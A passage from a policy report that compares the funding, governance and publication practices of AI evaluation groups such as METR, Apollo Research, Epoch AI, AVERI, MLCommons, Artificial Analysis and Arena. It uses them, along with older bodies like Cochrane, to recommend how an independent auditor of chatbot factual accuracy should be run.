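Charging for tests has advantages. If only groups with rich donors can afford to test models, there will be few testers, and donors will decide what they study. An adequate fee also pays for careful work, whereas the fees for pollution audits of factories in Gujarat were too low to do so.

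The weakness is that testers depend on repeat business. If a developer orders five tests a year at $200,000 each, a tester that angers it could lose $1 million a year, even though no single fee depends on a good result. Apollo could keep its market price under a system like Gujarat's, with random assignment and a central pool, and developers would lose only their choice of tester.

Apollo Research's approach to publishing also suits dangerous research better than accuracy tests. Apollo starts each new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing more. Similarly, METR (2026) sorts non-public information, including information about its funding and company relationships, into six levels of confidentiality. An accuracy auditor should instead publish everything except unreleased questions, private data and anything that would identify its test accounts.

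### Epoch AI and AVERI

Epoch AI measures the abilities of AI models and tracks the chips, money and data centres behind them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donors with dates and, in nearly every case, amounts. The list shows how much Epoch AI relies on Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

| Donor | Listed amount, June 2022 to October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
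| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | 96% |
| All other donors with listed amounts | $2.2 million | 4% |

The shares leave out gifts under $70,000, one grant with no stated amount and income from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of total income must be somewhat lower. It is still far above the 20% limit proposed for an accuracy auditor. One $22.7 million grant in October 2026 was ten times as large as all the other donors' listed gifts combined.

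This share of funding is less worrying from a foundation than from a developer, because a foundation has no chatbot to protect. But Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was another early investor in Anthropic. The larger risk is that the foundation stops its funding, as Cochrane's British funder did.

Epoch AI also lists its work with companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not how much they paid. It looks for partners who will give it full editorial independence. After the dispute over FrontierMath, it has good reason to insist on this independence and to disclose who has access to its data.

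Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that the shares will do well if AI becomes very important, which is also when its research will matter most. That makes some sense for a group that studies the industry as a whole, but an accuracy auditor shouldn't hold any developer's shares. It should keep its reserve in government bonds or similarly low-risk assets.

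AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works on how outsiders should audit AI companies. It leaves the auditing to others, apart from planned pilot projects. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded it and has proposed an inspector for AI auditors. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the institute's funding.

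AVERI's limit still lets a single donor provide 49% of its funding. AVERI also accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, while METR refuses them. A junior engineer may donate without giving any instructions but still own company shares worth millions of dollars. Brundage also discloses that five developers have offered AVERI free use of their models.

Some of AVERI's other donors have an interest in how AI auditing develops. Fathom promotes the licensing of private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI systems. AVERI launched with a three-member board that included Brundage and Mike McCormick, the founder of Halcyon Futures, another of its funders. None of this is unusual for a new nonprofit, whose first donors often want to help run it. But a single member would have less influence on the nine-member board proposed for an accuracy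 auditor.

AVERI's research could still help an accuracy auditor. One of its staff, Sean McGregor, has published BenchRisk, a method for judging how reliable AI tests are. An auditor could have an outside party apply BenchRisk to the private test set before the first round.

### Members, subscribers and investors

MLCommons is an association of companies, universities and other groups. Membership fees help fund it, and member companies have had a strong voice in governing it. Its founding board in 2020 had representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and one Harvard professor. It is best known for measuring how fast computers train and run AI models. Members can compare their products using rules they all helped to write. This works well for speed because members compete with one another and can check each other's results.

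MLCommons launched AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots, in December 2024 with about 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 hidden ones. An accuracy auditor could offer practice questions too, but a few hundred would be enough to explain the format. AILuminate also grades most systems against a reference group. A "Good" grade means the chatbot gave roughly as many unsafe answers as the reference systems did, so a buyer can't tell from the grade alone how often it fails. An accuracy auditor that graded this way could give an inaccurate product a good grade because its competitors made as many errors.

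Of today's AI evaluation institutes, Artificial Analysis covers the subject closest to the accuracy auditor's. It has released a tenth of the original questions in its AA-Omniscience test and kept the rest private. The questions are hard, which makes the test a poor measure of everyday errors. The company earns money from subscriptions and from private testing for customers that include AI developers. Its founders and investors control it and could sell it to anyone.

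That doesn't make its scores wrong. Its customers would have little use for rankings they didn't believe, and others can check some of its results because anyone can use many of the models it tests. A permanent public auditor could buy testing services from it. But readers would need to know how much each developer pays the company to judge the risk.

Arena, formerly LMArena, grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that year and another $150 million in January 2026. One of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose models Arena ranks. Arena sells evaluations to developers and other businesses. Developers also supply it with unreleased models, a practice that led to the dispute over private testing on its leaderboard.

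Arena's rankings come from visitors' votes, which measure what people like. Someone who asks about a drug dose usually doesn't know the right answer, so they may vote for the clearer or more confident reply. An accuracy auditor could still use Arena's huge supply of real questions. A random sample of the factual ones, with personal details removed, would be closer to everyday use than questions experts invent, although Arena's visitors probably know more about AI than most people.

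### The institutes beside three older models

The table compares the nine institutes with the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), Cochrane and a typical accredited testing laboratory.

| Organisation | Who pays | Who governs | Access and terms | What it publishes | Everyday factual accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Ministers | Unreleased models, by agreement | Research, software, selected results | Occasional studies |
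| CAISI | US taxpayers | Commerce Department | Unreleased models, by agreement | Guidance, selected results | Rarely |
| METR | Donors; developers give free tokens | Nonprofit board | Models, internal data and staff; companies can redact | Assessments, with notes on redactions | No |
| Apollo Research | Clients, including developers | Its own leadership | Unreleased models, under contract | Research, after a secrecy review | No |
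| Epoch AI | Mainly one foundation | Nonprofit board | Mostly public models and data | Scores, data, list of donors | No, mainly abilities |
| AVERI | Several donors, including developers' staff | Small nonprofit board | Pilot projects with companies | Papers and proposed standards | No |
| MLCommons | Members and sponsors | Board with strong company representation | Public models and members' own entries | Speed results, safety grades | No |
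| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and private clients | Founders and investors | Mostly models anyone can buy | Scores, methods, some questions | Partly, on hard questions |
| Arena | Investors and clients, including developers | Founders and investors | Public models, and private ones from developers | Rankings from votes | No, users' preferences |
| IFCN | Grants, including from technology companies, and fees | Poynter Institute | Evidence from applicants | Assessments of fact-checkers | No, fact-checkers' methods |
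| Cochrane | Library income and public grants | Trustees | Published studies, some unpublished data | Protocols and full reviews | No, medical treatments |
| Accredited laboratory | Clients | Its owners, with checks by an accreditor | Samples from clients | Usually a private report to the client | Only if a client orders it |

Accredited laboratories get the most thorough outside checks but usually publish the least, because their results belong to the client. Cochrane publishes far more, but no accreditor visits to check its reviewers' competence. An accuracy auditor would need both Cochrane's openness and the laboratories' inspections, and none of the nine AI institutes has both. Apollo has been working towards certificates for information security and AI management, but neither would show that its test results are correct.

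### What an accuracy auditor should copy

The most important feature to copy is Artificial Analysis's practice of testing products that anyone can buy. METR has to negotiate with developers because it studies unreleased models and company records. An accuracy auditor testing a public chatbot has no reason to let the developer redact anything or withdraw quietly. If a developer closes the auditor's accounts, the auditor can open others or ask volunteers to collect answers, and it should publish what happened.

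It should also copy several rules from the other institutes:

- METR's refusal of donations from developers' employees, extended to free tokens and to people with large shareholdings in a developer
- METR's right to tell readers about redactions, for the few tests that need private access
- Epoch AI's list of donors and dates, with an amount for every grant and every contract
- Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result, and its rule that staff with a financial interest can't work on the test
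- AILuminate's practice questions, in much smaller numbers.

Early in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and the same people or others later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR, which disclosed this in August, believes they reached nothing sensitive. To guard against similar attacks, an accuracy auditor should keep unreleased questions on separate machines and give each grader only the questions they need.

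Hospital tools are the main exception to the rule about public products. If a test needs the vendor's cooperation, the hospital should put the terms in its purchase contract, before the vendor has seen any results. The vendor would get a fixed time to point out errors and private data, but no veto. If the vendor withdrew after the test began, the auditor would publish the vendor's name, the date of withdrawal and any results already collected.

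These differences are a reason to be careful about giving the job to an existing institute. METR or the UK AI Security Institute could learn to run an accuracy test, and using one of them as a host would save the founder a year or two of hiring. But a developer angry about its error rate could threaten to stop sharing unreleased models, and the institute might decide to soften its accuracy report so that safety testing could continue. That might even be the right choice for safety, but a separate accuracy auditor wouldn't have to make it.

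Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis rely less on private access, so they would be better partners. Either could collect answers or run the AI grader under contract, while the new auditor kept control of the questions, the marking rules and the publication date. The auditor would have to disclose the partner's income from developers and have its custodian regrade a sample of the work. It should also be able to change partners without losing its test set.
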